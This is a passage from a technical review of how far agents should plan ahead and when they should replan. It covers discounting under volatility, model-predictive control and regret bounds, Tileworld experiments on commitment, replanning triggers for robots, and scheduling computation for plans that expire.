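With β = 0.9, γ = 0.5 and *κ* = 1, this limit is 4 when *a* is 2, about 0.4 when *a* is 0.02, and zero when *a* is 0. An agent that cannot influence later states loses nothing by considering only immediate rewards. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommendation system whose current suggestions don't affect the results of later ones.

This gives another reason to look less far ahead in some volatile environments. Suppose an outside change has a 20 percent chance at each step of determining the next state, whatever the agent does. The action variation then falls by a fifth, because the agent's choice matters only in the other 80 percent of cases.

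Limited observation has a similar effect. Lefebvre and Durand took 10,000 random environments with ten states each and merged states so that the agent could distinguish fewer of them. As they merged more states, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall. An agent that couldn't distinguish any states did best by considering only immediate rewards. They also trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart. With exact sensors, the largest discount factor tested (0.98) worked best. With slightly noisy sensors, a smaller one could do better, and with very noisy sensors every controller failed. These controllers were reactive policies, and the discount factor affected only their training, so this result is weaker evidence about agents that search before acting.

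A model may also be accurate in some parts of the environment and wrong in others, in which case no single horizon suits all of it. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to estimate how much its model's errors would accumulate over different numbers of steps from each state. The agent then gave less weight to predictions over horizons with large estimated errors.

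In one test, an agent that adjusted its prediction horizon had to find a goal in a maze of four rooms. Its model was perfect in three rooms, but in the fourth it predicted a random position after every move. The agent's average horizon fell to zero in the fourth room and stayed longer elsewhere. It learned the task faster than an agent that used no model, while an agent with a fixed horizon of five steps failed to learn it. The agents with models used their predictions to train their policies, not to choose each move, but the reason for shortening the horizon applies to both uses.

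The method worked less well when the agent had to learn the model at the same time. In simulated navigation and movement tasks, adapting the horizon helped only after Xiao and colleagues trained the model on the half of the data where its accumulated errors were smallest, so that it specialized in what it could predict. The best fixed horizon was a single step. Learning where a model is wrong takes time, so the error estimates may lag behind if the model or the environment keeps changing.

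### Model-predictive control

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, describe model-predictive control as a loop that an agent with a horizon of *k* steps repeats until the task ends:

1. Observe the current state and obtain the latest forecasts for the next *k* steps.
2. Compute the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over those steps, plus an estimated cost for whatever comes afterward.
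3. Carry out the first action and discard the rest of the plan.
4. Move the horizon forward by one step and start again.

The robot might plan through eight doors, pass one, look around, and plan through the next eight. It will eventually pass through all 20 doors without planning more than eight ahead at any point.

An agent's estimate of what comes after its planning horizon is called the terminal value, or terminal cost if the agent is minimizing. Without it, the agent would plan as if the task ended at the horizon. Suppose one route takes a robot through eight doors in 40 seconds but leaves it 60 seconds from its destination, while another takes 50 seconds and leaves it 20 seconds away. A robot that counts only the time within its horizon will choose the first route and take 100 seconds in total. If it adds the estimated remaining time, it will choose the second and arrive in 70 seconds.

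For an agent that maximizes discounted rewards, the value of a plan with a horizon of *H* steps is

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γ^(*H*−1) *r*_(*H*−1) + γ^*H* *V*(*s*_*H*)

where *r*ₜ is the predicted reward at step *t*, *s*_*H* is the predicted state at the end of the plan, and *V* is the terminal value. If *V* were exactly right, one step of look-ahead would be enough. If *V* is poor, the agent needs a longer horizon so that the discounting reduces its influence. Xiao and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, combines search with learned values in this way.

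A poor terminal cost may explain a puzzling result in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (Nguyen, 2025). A controller had to follow a moving target with a horizon one-tenth as long as the task. Its performance worsened sharply for tasks of 60 to 120 steps, then recovered for longer ones. Nguyen suggests that the terminal cost rewarded the controller for matching the target's position at the end of the horizon, even when the target was about to move somewhere very different.

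A short horizon can work well with replanning because only the first action of each plan has to be good. If a wheel slips or someone shuts a door, the next plan starts from the robot's actual position. The planner in Labiosa and Hanna's noise experiment carried out every plan to the end, so it lacked this correction. Replanning stops small errors from accumulating over a whole journey, but it does not repair a wrong model.

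The distant future also tends to have little influence on the best first action. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, derived exact formulas for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control action and an outside disturbance. Suppose the robot tries to stay on the center line of a corridor. Its distance from the line is *x*, its steering correction is *u*, and uneven flooring pushes it sideways by *w*, so that its next distance is *x* + *u* + *w*. It pays a cost of *x*² + *u*² at each step. If the pushes are independent and average zero, their formula gives the best correction as

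*u* = −0.62 (*x* + *w*₀ + 0.38*w*₁ + 0.15*w*₂ + 0.06*w*₃ + …)

where *w*₀ is the coming push, *w*₁ is the one after it, and so on for as many pushes as the robot can forecast. Each push counts for only 38 percent as much as the one before, because the robot can leave most of the correction for later.

### What forecasts are worth

Yu and colleagues measure a controller's performance by its dynamic regret, which is its total cost minus the cost of a controller that knew the whole future from the start. In the corridor example, each further push the robot can forecast removes about 85 percent of the remaining avoidable cost, so forecasting three pushes removes more than 99 percent of the original avoidable cost.

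For a task of *T* steps, the number of forecasts needed to keep the total regret below a constant grows only with the logarithm of *T*. The corridor robot would need between one and two more forecasts for a journey ten times as long. These results also hold when an adversary chooses the most damaging disturbances allowed within a limit. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) likewise proves that regret falls exponentially with the length of the forecast for systems whose costs change over time, given a terminal cost that keeps the controller stable.

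But Yu and colleagues assume that the forecasts are exact and that the rules of the system are known and fixed. Lin, Hu and colleagues allow for errors, and show that errors about the near future do more damage than errors about the distant future. In the corridor example, a one-meter error in the forecast of the coming push changes the robot's correction by 62 centimeters, while the same error about a push five steps later changes it by half a centimeter. Forecasts can therefore become less accurate with distance without doing much harm. *Distributed Truncated Predictive Control for Networked Systems under Uncertainty* (2023) similarly concludes, from a simulation of a building's energy use, that accurate short-range forecasts are better than "decent" ones over the whole horizon.

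*Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) extends the analysis to Markov decision processes whose transition rules and rewards change over time. The agent receives forecasts of these changes for the next *k* steps, uses them to plan, and takes the first action of the plan. If the forecasts are exact and the effects of mistakes fade over time, the upper bound on regret falls exponentially as *k* increases. The bound also does not blow up when forecast error grows with distance, provided the error grows more slowly than exponentially.

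In one simulation, jobs queued for three servers of very different speeds, and the arrival rate kept changing. With exact forecasts of at least eight steps, the method did better than two standard rules for assigning jobs. In another test with a horizon of ten steps, the variance of the forecast error rose to 40 times its initial value by the last step, yet the regret only about doubled.

Errors about how the system works are more dangerous than errors about outside disturbances. Lin, Hu and colleagues can guarantee good performance only if errors about the rules are small enough, because a controller with a bad enough model can't even keep the system stable. Nguyen's experiments show how this affects the best horizon. A neural network learned to predict the parameters of a linear system, and a controller used its predictions at various stages of training. The regret over a task was:

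| Training steps | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 727 | 3,073 | 10 million | 260 billion |
| 50 | 26.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| 1,000 | 40.9 | 3.06 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| 50,000 | 35.9 | 2.19 | 0.077 | 0.075 |

With the nearly untrained network, every extension of the horizon made performance much worse. After 50 training steps, a horizon of ten was still the best, but looking further ahead did only moderate harm. With the well-trained network, a horizon of ten had hundreds of times the regret of a horizon of 50, while going from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. So in this system, a longer horizon is fairly safe with a decent model but very harmful with a very bad one.

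Nguyen also tested errors in the forecast disturbances alone. At the highest error level, a horizon of 20 worked best for a 100-step task, and regret fluctuated and rose at longer horizons. With only five runs, the exact optimum is uncertain. All these experiments used linear systems, and Nguyen leaves open how to choose the best horizon for a given level of error.

Some controllers adjust the horizon as they run. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes one that uses reinforcement learning to find the best length from the current state. Another, which manages a building's energy, sets its horizon according to the available forecasts and how slowly the building warms and cools. This reduces computation without worsening performance.

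### Volatility as a discount

A simple calculation, worked out here as an illustration and not taken from these papers, shows how quickly volatility can shorten the useful horizon. Suppose that at each step there is a probability *p* that the agent's forecast becomes void. Once that happens, the agent's earlier choices make no difference to its later rewards. The forecast is still valid after *t* steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*. The agent already multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, so the weight of that reward in its present decision is

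γ^*t* · (1 − *p*)^*t* = [γ(1 − *p*)]^*t*

Volatility therefore has the same effect as reducing the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − *p*). If *g* is this effective discount factor, the first *n* steps contain a share 1 − *g*^*n* of the total weight. The share reaches 95 percent at *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(*g*). For γ = 0.99, the results are:

| Chance per step that the forecast becomes void (*p*) | Effective discount factor | Steps containing 95% of the weight |
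|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 298 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 149 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 13 |

If an agent's discount factor γ is 0.99, even a 1 percent chance per step that the environment changes and invalidates the plan halves the useful planning horizon. The effect is much smaller for an agent that discounts the future heavily. If γ is 0.8, raising that chance from 0 to 5 percent shortens the horizon only from about 13 steps to 11.

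If an agent includes *p* in its calculations, looking further ahead than this wastes computation on rewards that hardly affect its decision, but it does not make the plan worse. Looking further is riskier for an agent that ignores *p*, because such an agent may accept a delay now for a distant reward that it will probably never collect.

### When change calls for looking further

The calculation supports the rule "more volatility, shorter horizon" only if a change cancels the consequences of the agent's earlier actions. Irreversible actions don't meet this condition. Suppose the robot can save ten seconds by going through a one-way door, but will then lose one second at every later step because it is on the wrong side of the building. With γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.2, the effective discount factor puts the later losses at about five seconds, so the shortcut appears worthwhile. But changes elsewhere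 in the building don't unlock the door. If the losses continue regardless, the correct discount factor is still 0.99 and their total is 100 seconds. To avoid this mistake, the robot needs to consider the distant future, though it needs to predict very little about the building.

Zhang, Nakahira and Qu give a more extreme example. An agent must immediately enter one of two states and can never leave it. One of the states, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 per step, but only after the agent's forecast ends. The agent therefore can't tell which state is better and has an even chance of losing every future reward. Its expected loss grows in proportion to the length of the task. Any fixed horizon fails in some version of this problem, because the rewards can always start after the horizon ends. The guarantees for short horizons don't apply here because they require the effects of a mistake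 to fade, and the agent can't leave the state it chose.

Changes that the agent can forecast are another exception. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu simulated a charging station for electric cars where the price of electricity fluctuated between 2 and 18. A controller that knew the coming prices could wait for cheap periods and still charge every car before it left. With a horizon of at least seven steps, it did most of its charging when the price was below 8. Looking ahead to the next cheap period saves more when the price varies more. The probability *p* should therefore include only changes that the agent fails to predict.

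In the extreme case, one observation can reveal the whole future. Yu and colleagues describe a system in which every disturbance pushes in the same direction, with left and right equally likely. A single forecast is then as useful as an infinite number, so the agent can plan far ahead without any more. Similarly, *Predictive Linear Online Tracking for Unknown Targets* (2024) tested a controller that learns how a target moves while following it. When the target moved in a circle, so that its position changed but the rule behind its movement stayed the same, longer horizons did not increase the regret.

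Volatility can also justify looking further ahead for places where the agent will have a choice. Suppose the robot can take an east corridor to a single elevator or a central corridor to a lobby with two elevators. The trip takes 50 seconds by the east corridor and 55 by the central one, plus 60 seconds if no elevator on that route is working. If each elevator has an independent 20 percent chance of being out of service when the robot arrives, the east corridor takes 62 seconds on average and the central one 57.4. The central corridor becomes faster on average once the chance of failure exceeds about 9 percent.

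The robot can account for this advantage only if its plan extends as far as the elevators. It doesn't need to predict which elevator will be working, because it can choose when it reaches the lobby. But if the plan commits in advance to one elevator, its estimated value won't include the benefit of having a second. To include that benefit, the planner has to consider what the robot could do after each possible failure, which takes more search than a single fixed sequence of actions.

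A good terminal value can reduce the need for a long horizon in such cases. For example, an engineer could assign a lower value to positions behind one-way doors than to positions with several ways onward. The robot could then plan only a few doors ahead and still avoid getting trapped. These values are hard to get right. For nonlinear systems, the guarantee by Lin, Hu and colleagues requires each plan to end close to the state that an all-knowing controller would have reached, and they acknowledge that this state is generally unknown. In a volatile building, the terminal values can also go out of date. If the robot learned them when the elevators were reliable, it will keep choosing the east corridor.

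## How long to follow a plan before reconsidering it

Standard model-predictive control replaces the plan after every step or every few steps. This works for the delivery robot if planning takes a few milliseconds. But if planning takes two seconds and passing a door takes three, a robot that stops to replan at every door stands still for 40 percent of the trip. It could save most of that time by following each plan for longer, at the risk of driving a long way toward a door that someone has locked since it last planned.

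### The argument for commitment

Bratman and colleagues argued in 1988 that an agent with limited time benefits from sticking to its plans. In their design, a quick compatibility filter discards options that conflict with the current plan before the agent spends time deliberating. A filter override lets a conflicting option through if it meets preset conditions, such as promising an unusually large saving. The agent then deliberates about the remaining options and may still decide to keep its plan.

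Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display and takes a new tube along. In one scenario, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast off. Turning it up is so much easier than replacing the tube that reconsidering is worthwhile. In another, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie works through a complicated comparison and correctly concludes that repair is slightly better, but going ahead with the replacement would have freed Rosie sooner for the next job. In a third, Rosie finds a spare tube at the site and ignores it. This can be the right decision even if the spare is slightly better, because comparing the tubes might take time that Rosie needs for more important work.

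Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of a conflicting option, and bold when it ignores the option. They argue that no filter override can make an agent cautious only when it should be. With a sensitive override, the agent wastes time on cases like the repairable tube, and with an insensitive one, it misses cases like the contrast control. If a mechanism could pick out exactly the options worth switching to, the agent would not need to deliberate. A designer can only set the sensitivity according to what is usually at stake. Rosie should reconsider whenever there might be a way to save an expensive picture tube, but should carry on with the plan when the choice is between two nearly identical tubes.

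The check must also take much less computing than deliberation, as Cariani emphasizes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. Otherwise the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. Pollack and Ringuette's Tileworld provides an example of such a check. In this simulated grid, an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. The agent can deliberate by dividing each hole's score by a measure of how far it would have to travel to fetch the tiles and fill the hole. The check only compares scores. With a threshold of three points, an agent on its way to a five-point hole ignores a new seven-point hole but stops to consider a nine-point one.

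### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) uses a simpler Tileworld in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. It applies the terms "bold" and "cautious" to fixed policies rather than single decisions. The bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, the cautious agent replans at every step, and an agent in between replans after a fixed number of steps.

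Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because they spent less time replanning. When it changed very fast, cautious agents did better because bold agents kept heading for holes that no longer existed. Longer planning times favored bold agents, since cautious agents replanned at every step. But a bold agent that also replanned whenever its target disappeared did better than the more cautious agents.

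A rough calculation, devised here as an illustration, shows why this exception helps so much. Suppose that making a plan takes as long as *c* steps of movement, that the agent replans every *k* steps, and that each step brings a small probability *λ* of a change that makes the rest of the plan useless. Planning adds *c*/*k* to the time for each step. A change arrives on average halfway between two plans and wastes the *k*/2 steps that follow it. The total loss per step is therefore about

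*L*(*k*) = *c*/*k* + *λk*/2

which is smallest at *k* = √(2*c*/*λ*). (The approximation holds while *λk* is well below 1.) With *c* = 2 and *λ* = 0.01, the agent should replan every 20 steps, and it loses 0.2 steps' worth of time per step. If planning takes four times as long, the best interval doubles to 40 steps. If the world becomes four times as volatile, the best interval halves.

If the agent notices each change immediately and replans only then, it loses *λc*, or 0.02 steps' worth of time per step, a tenth as much as with the best fixed interval. But if checking for changes takes 0.18 of a step's time at every step, the agent does no better than by replanning every 20 steps. The delivery robot also can't react to a locked door until it sees the door or hears about it.

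Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles of tiles, and choose between tiles that earned different scores. With more to decide, the agent could gain more from deliberating. The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

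More committed agents tended to score higher. As the world changed faster, the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one grew and then shrank, but it never became negative. The difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates of change. At the slowest rate, scores varied widely between trials because an agent sometimes had time for every task. At the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything.

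Volatility affects the value of commitment in two opposing ways. When the environment changes slowly, few new options appear, and the agent has time to consider them. As changes become more frequent, an agent that considers each one spends more time deliberating and misses more opportunities meanwhile, which favors commitment. But plans also become outdated sooner, so an agent that keeps to its plan is more likely to be pursuing a goal that has vanished or passing up a better one. Pollack adds that each success matters more in a fast-changing environment, because the agent can complete only a small share of the available tasks.

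At high rates of change, cautious agents overtook bold ones in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments but not in Pollack's, probably because the agents were committed to their plans in different ways. Pollack's filter screens out new options that conflict with the plan, but it need not screen out evidence that the plan has failed. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, an agent gives up a plan once it believes the plan can no longer work. Kinny and Georgeff's basic bold agent kept following its plan even when the plan could no longer work. Their improved version, which noticed when its target disappeared, beat the cautious agents, as this explanation predicts. The Tileworld evidence therefore supports ignoring most competing options, but not ignoring signs that the current plan can't succeed.

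### Reconsidering by decision theory

In these experiments, the designer chose how committed the agent would be to its plan. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge had the agent decide for itself, as it ran, when to reconsider. Following Russell and Wefald, they treated reconsidering as a computation that the agent should do only when the estimated benefit is greater than that of carrying on with the plan.

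Their Tileworld agent always heads for the nearest hole. At each step, it estimates how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated, which requires knowing how often holes appear but not where. It then divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by that estimate. If its target is closer than the result, it continues, and otherwise it reconsiders. For example, if the average distance is 12 squares and the agent estimates that three holes have appeared, the result is 4, so it continues toward a hole three squares away but reconsiders if its target is eight squares away.

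Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with bold and cautious ones on a 20-by-20 grid, with planning times of zero, one, two and four steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did best at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one until the world advanced about 28 steps for each step the agent took, after which the cautious one did better. The bold agent's lead at slower rates of change is odd, since the cautious agent could replan at every step without delay. Perhaps the cautious agent lost time by changing course for new holes.

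With longer planning times, the adaptive agent scored only about as well as the bold one. Schut and Wooldridge still prefer the adaptive agent because it made far fewer moves. But an agent that spends more time planning has less time to move, so making fewer moves is an advantage only if moving uses fuel or another resource that planning doesn't.

The adaptive agent committed for shorter periods when the world changed faster, as expected. It also committed for shorter periods when planning took longer, which is the opposite of what the calculation with *c* and *λ* implies. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more changes occur during a longer planning period, so the agent should replan sooner. But their general theory subtracts a penalty for time spent deliberating, and the rule they used in the Tileworld omits it, so nothing discouraged the agent from replanning often when planning was slow.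 The result is therefore weak evidence that slow planners should replan more often.

Cariani also objects that the rule ignores the scores of the holes and how close the new ones are, and that it would need to change if the agent had a different goal, such as reaching a certain score as soon as possible. Cariani argues against reconsidering at fixed intervals as well, because the need to reconsider depends on what has changed, not on how much time has passed. Cariani proposes that the agent reconsider when a conflicting option is much better in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For example, the delivery robot might reconsider its route when it passes an open elevator. If the elevator is going the wrong way, the robot will discover that when it deliberates.

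Commitment is useful only to agents that can't work out the best action for every situation in advance. *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, by Simari and Parsons, compared the adaptive agent with agents that follow a precomputed policy, which gives an action for every state and so requires no commitment. Even a grid of seven by seven squares has about 10¹⁶ states, because any combination of squares may contain holes. Simari and Parsons therefore simplified the problem, for example by having the agent consider only the three nearest holes. On the small grid, their best policy beat the adaptive agent even when the adaptive agent could plan instantly. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, the simplified policies left out too much information, and the adaptive agent did far better when the world changed slowly and was never worse. These experiments were early and their simplifications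 fairly crude, but the results fit the argument of Bratman and colleagues that commitment makes up for limited computing power.

### Choosing between a plan and a reaction

A robot with a good reactive policy can also act for a while without any plan. Labiosa and Hanna used reinforcement learning to train a controller that repeatedly chose between a single reactive action and a short, medium or long plan (5, 10 or 15 steps in three of their five simulated environments). The reactive policy was a group of four neural networks, which had learned from the planner's solutions to half of the tasks and often failed on the others.

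The controller did not observe the environment directly. It received a score for the networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same information from its last few decisions. Labiosa and Hanna measured the average total time for planning and acting, so lower numbers are better:

| Environment | Learned controller | Always react | Always short plans | Always medium plans | Always long plans |
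|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 306.1 | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 126.7 | 27.2 | 32.0 |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 |

The learned controller beat every fixed strategy in all five environments. With the robot arm, it took less than half as long as the best fixed strategy, but in open navigation it took only 4 percent less time. Short plans did worst with the boxes, where five steps are too few to find a solution and a wrong push can make the task impossible.

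With the robot arm, 77 percent of the controller's choices were reactive. That figure overstates how much it relied on reaction, because a reactive choice covers one step and a plan covers at least five. If every plan ran to its full length, about two-thirds of the arm's steps were part of plans.

When Labiosa and Hanna made planning slower, the controller planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. They conclude that it had learned when to plan but not how long to plan. The mix did change in the noise experiment described earlier, where even a little noise made the controller react more often and choose far fewer long plans. With still more noise, it reacted slightly less often and used a few more short and medium plans, probably because the reactive policy still failed on unfamiliar tasks.

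These results are a poor guide to volatile environments. The planner had an exact model, and the environment didn't change while it computed. Both conditions make planning look better than it would in a busy building. But the ban on interrupting a plan makes long plans look worse. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger in a changing environment.

### Fixed intervals, event triggers and learned rules

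An agent can replan at fixed intervals, in response to events, or according to a learned rule. Most robots that produce actions in chunks use a fixed interval, according to *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026). *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) finds that short intervals make motion jerky and long ones slow the robot's responses, so performance peaks at an interval in between.

Newer methods vary the commitment length. The method in *Commit While Futures Agree* predicts the results of several candidate chunks and commits for as long as the predictions agree. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) trains a separate module to choose how many actions to carry out, given the current observation and the proposed chunk. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) argues that such methods don't address why robots perform badly when they replan often. If the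 cause is a flaw in how the robot produces its chunks, better timing only works around it.

A good trigger for replanning can save a lot of computation. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested a language-model agent that replans when its partner's behavior contradicts its expectations. In one setting, the agent replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533, compared with 43 replans and a reward of 1,490 when it replanned at regular intervals, and 119 replans and a reward of 1,480 when another language model decided. Some of the alternatives earned more in other settings, but none did so consistently. According to *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), each replan takes longer as a language-model agent accumulates text, so these savings grow over a long task.

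Replanning when a trigger fires doesn't always work better than replanning at fixed intervals with the same amount of computing. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) reviews nine earlier works and finds few fair comparisons. In one of them, replacing a learned trigger with a fixed interval that used the same amount of computing raised the task cost by 35 percent, but only at one setting on one simulated system. In another, choosing when to replan based on the robot's situation worked better in one type of task, while fixed schedules did as well or better in others. None of the nine works compared its rule with replanning at random times.

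Honda, Yonetani and colleagues (2023), in *When to Replan?*, compared all three approaches on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot had a map of no-entry areas, but the map did not include ten other obstacles, some of them moving. One program planned the overall route, which took a second, and another steered the robot along it. The rules differed only in when the robot replanned its route. Honda and colleagues ran 100 trips with each rule on each map, and the learned rule trained on the same map layouts. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the goal without a collision, with the average number of replans per trip in parentheses:

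| When the robot replans | 9 no-entry areas | 16 no-entry areas | 25 no-entry areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33 | 27 | 24 |
| Every meter | 66 (22) | 62 (22) | 82 (20) |
| Every second | 64 (31) | 70 (31) | 79 (27) |
| After three seconds without moving | 67 (9) | 64 (7) | 71 (8) |
| Learned rule | 64 (14) | 77 (26) | 87 (21) |

Whether the robot replanned at all made a large difference on every map. On the simplest map, the choice of rule hardly mattered, and waiting until the robot was stuck used the fewest replans. On the other two, the learned rule had the highest success rate, but it beat the best simple rule by only five to seven percentage points, which could be chance with 100 trips.

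The best replanning rule also depended on the route planner. On the map with 16 areas, Honda and colleagues tested the RRT\* planner, which samples routes at random and may return a different one each time. With this planner, replanning only when stuck succeeded on 65 percent of trips, compared with 57 percent for replanning every second and 58 percent for the learned rule. Frequent replanning can make a robot switch back and forth between routes, and an inconsistent planner makes this more likely.

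These results suggest the following procedure for choosing a rule:

1. Test several fixed intervals, from replanning at every step to finishing each plan, in conditions with different rates of change. If one interval works well in all of them, use it.
2. If frequent replanning does harm, find out whether the cause is the time it takes or disagreement between successive plans. A longer interval helps with both, but a more consistent planner may be a better remedy for disagreement.
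3. List the events that would make a plan useless, such as a locked door on the route, and add a trigger for each one that the agent can detect cheaply. Then lengthen the fixed interval, but keep it as a backup for events that the agent misses. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses such a combination, in which the agent replans at regular intervals and also when it takes too long to complete part of the plan.
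4. Add a trigger for new opportunities only if some are worth much more than the current goal, and set its threshold high enough to exclude the rest.
5. Compare the triggers with a fixed interval that uses the same total computing, and drop any that don't improve the results.
6. Train a rule only if the right moment to replan depends on a mixture of circumstances that simple triggers don't capture, and if the training conditions resemble those the agent will face. Honda and colleagues' robot would have little use for a learned rule on the map with nine areas, where replanning only when stuck worked as well as anything else. On the map with 25 areas, a learned rule may be worth training, but a new building or route planner would require testing it again and perhaps retraining it.

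## Planning while the world keeps moving

The delivery robot can plan the next stretch of its route while it drives the current one. If the new plan is ready when it reaches the next door, the planning causes no delay. But the building keeps changing in the meantime, and an elevator may leave before the robot has finished planning a route that depends on it. In its simplest form, the value of computation subtracts a fixed amount for each second of computing. Here, a plan may keep its full value until a certain moment and then lose all of it, and that moment differs from plan to plan.

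### Plans that expire during the search

In the early 1990s, Thomas Dean, Mark Boddy and others studied deliberation scheduling, in which an agent that must keep acting decides when to work on each of its upcoming decisions. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a version by Boddy and Dean. Each decision has its own deadline and performance profile, and the agent divides a single processor's time among the decisions to maximize their total quality.

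Suppose the robot will reach one junction in four seconds and another in ten. Each of the first two seconds of planning for the nearer junction saves three seconds of travel, and each later second saves one. Every second of planning for the farther junction saves two. Boddy and Dean's method works backward from the last deadline, assigning each second to the open decision that would gain most from it. The farther junction gets the last six seconds, because the robot has already passed the nearer one. The first four seconds are split evenly, with the robot planning for the nearer junction for two seconds and then turning to the farther one. This saves 22 seconds of travel in total, compared with 20 if the robot had planned for the nearer junction until it arrived there. The method is optimal when each extra second of planning for a decision saves no more than the one before, as is the case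 here.

In this example the robot must make both decisions, so planning for each adds to the total. By contrast, a planner searching for a single route has many half-finished plans for the same trip and needs only one of them to succeed. Shperberg and colleagues describe an agent that can reach the airport by taxi or by bus. Working out the details of the bus plan is useful only if the agent can finish before the bus leaves. A 2018 planner by Cashmore and colleagues estimated the latest time each partial plan could start, and dropped the plan once that time had passed.

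Besides dropping expired plans, a planner has to decide which of the remaining ones to work on. If two partial plans each need five more minutes of computing and both expire in six minutes, a planner that divides its time equally between them finishes neither. Shperberg and colleagues therefore look for the schedule that maximizes the chance of completing at least one plan in time. For each partial plan, their method needs the chance that it leads to a solution, the likely amount of computing it still needs, and the likely time at which it will expire. The expiry time may stay uncertain until the plan is complete, because the last action added may be the one that depends on catching a particular bus.

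Finding the best schedule for dividing computing time among partial plans is provably NP-hard, even if the planner knows all the deadlines. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem contains the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The time before the deadline is the size of the bag, the computing that a partial plan needs is the size of an item, and the plan's chance of success is the item's value. There is a fast method for cases where the deadlines are known and returns diminish, meaning that each extra unit of computing raises a plan's chance of success by less than the one before. But planning rarely has diminishing returns at the start, because a partial plan usually has almost no chance of being complete until it has received substantial computing.

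Their practical rule gives the next slice of time to the partial plan with the highest score

*Q* = *α*/E[*D*] − ln(1 − *f*(*e*))/*e*

where E[*D*] is the plan's expected deadline and *f*(*e*) is its chance of success if it receives *e* units of computing without interruption. The rule sets *e* to the amount that makes the second part of the score as large as possible, so this part measures success per unit of computing. The first part favors early deadlines, and *α* sets its weight.

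In tests with various probability distributions, some taken from a planner for a robot logistics contest, the greedy rule produced a usable plan in an average of 82 percent of attempts when deadlines were known. Always working on the plan most likely to succeed did so in 58 percent, and sharing time equally in 33 percent. With uncertain deadlines, the figures were 73, 45 and 39 percent. The best value of *α* was zero, so an extra preference for early deadlines did not help. Deadlines still affected the choice through *f*, because a plan that will probably expire has a low chance of success.

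The rule can still choose badly. In a made-up example, two partial plans expire in six minutes. One needs five minutes of computing and has an 80 percent chance of working, while the other needs two minutes and has a 50 percent chance. With *α* at zero, their scores are 0.32 and 0.35, so the rule starts with the shorter job. If that fails, only four minutes remain, which is too little time to finish the better plan. Shperberg and colleagues also simplified the problem in their experiments by supplying the probabilities and keeping the set of partial plans fixed. A working planner would have to estimate the probabilities as it searched, while constantly adding new partial plans.

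The rule also ignores the cost of carrying out each plan. If taking a taxi involves no deadline, the rule always favors the taxi, even when the agent would almost certainly catch the cheaper bus. *Trading Plan Cost for Timeliness in Situated Temporal Planning* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues) adds a cost for each plan and a cost for ending up with no plan at all. If the cost of failure is high, the planner should make sure it has a plan ready, but if that cost is low, it can risk ending up with none while it looks for a cheaper plan.

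When plans differ in cost, the best schedule for working on them may depend on how the search goes. In one example, failure costs 100 and there is time for two more units of computing. A plan that costs 15 will certainly be ready after one unit. A plan that costs 10 has an even chance of being ready after one unit, and a free plan has a one-in-ten chance. The planner should first work on the plan that costs 10. If that succeeds, it should spend the second unit on the free plan, and if not, it should complete the certain one. The expected cost is 12, compared with 12.5 for the best fixed order. When the costs of different plans depend on one another, finding even the first step of the best schedule is PSPACE-hard, and researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Since the planner has to choose a schedule while its options are expiring, it has to rely on heuristics.

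### Pausing and slowing down

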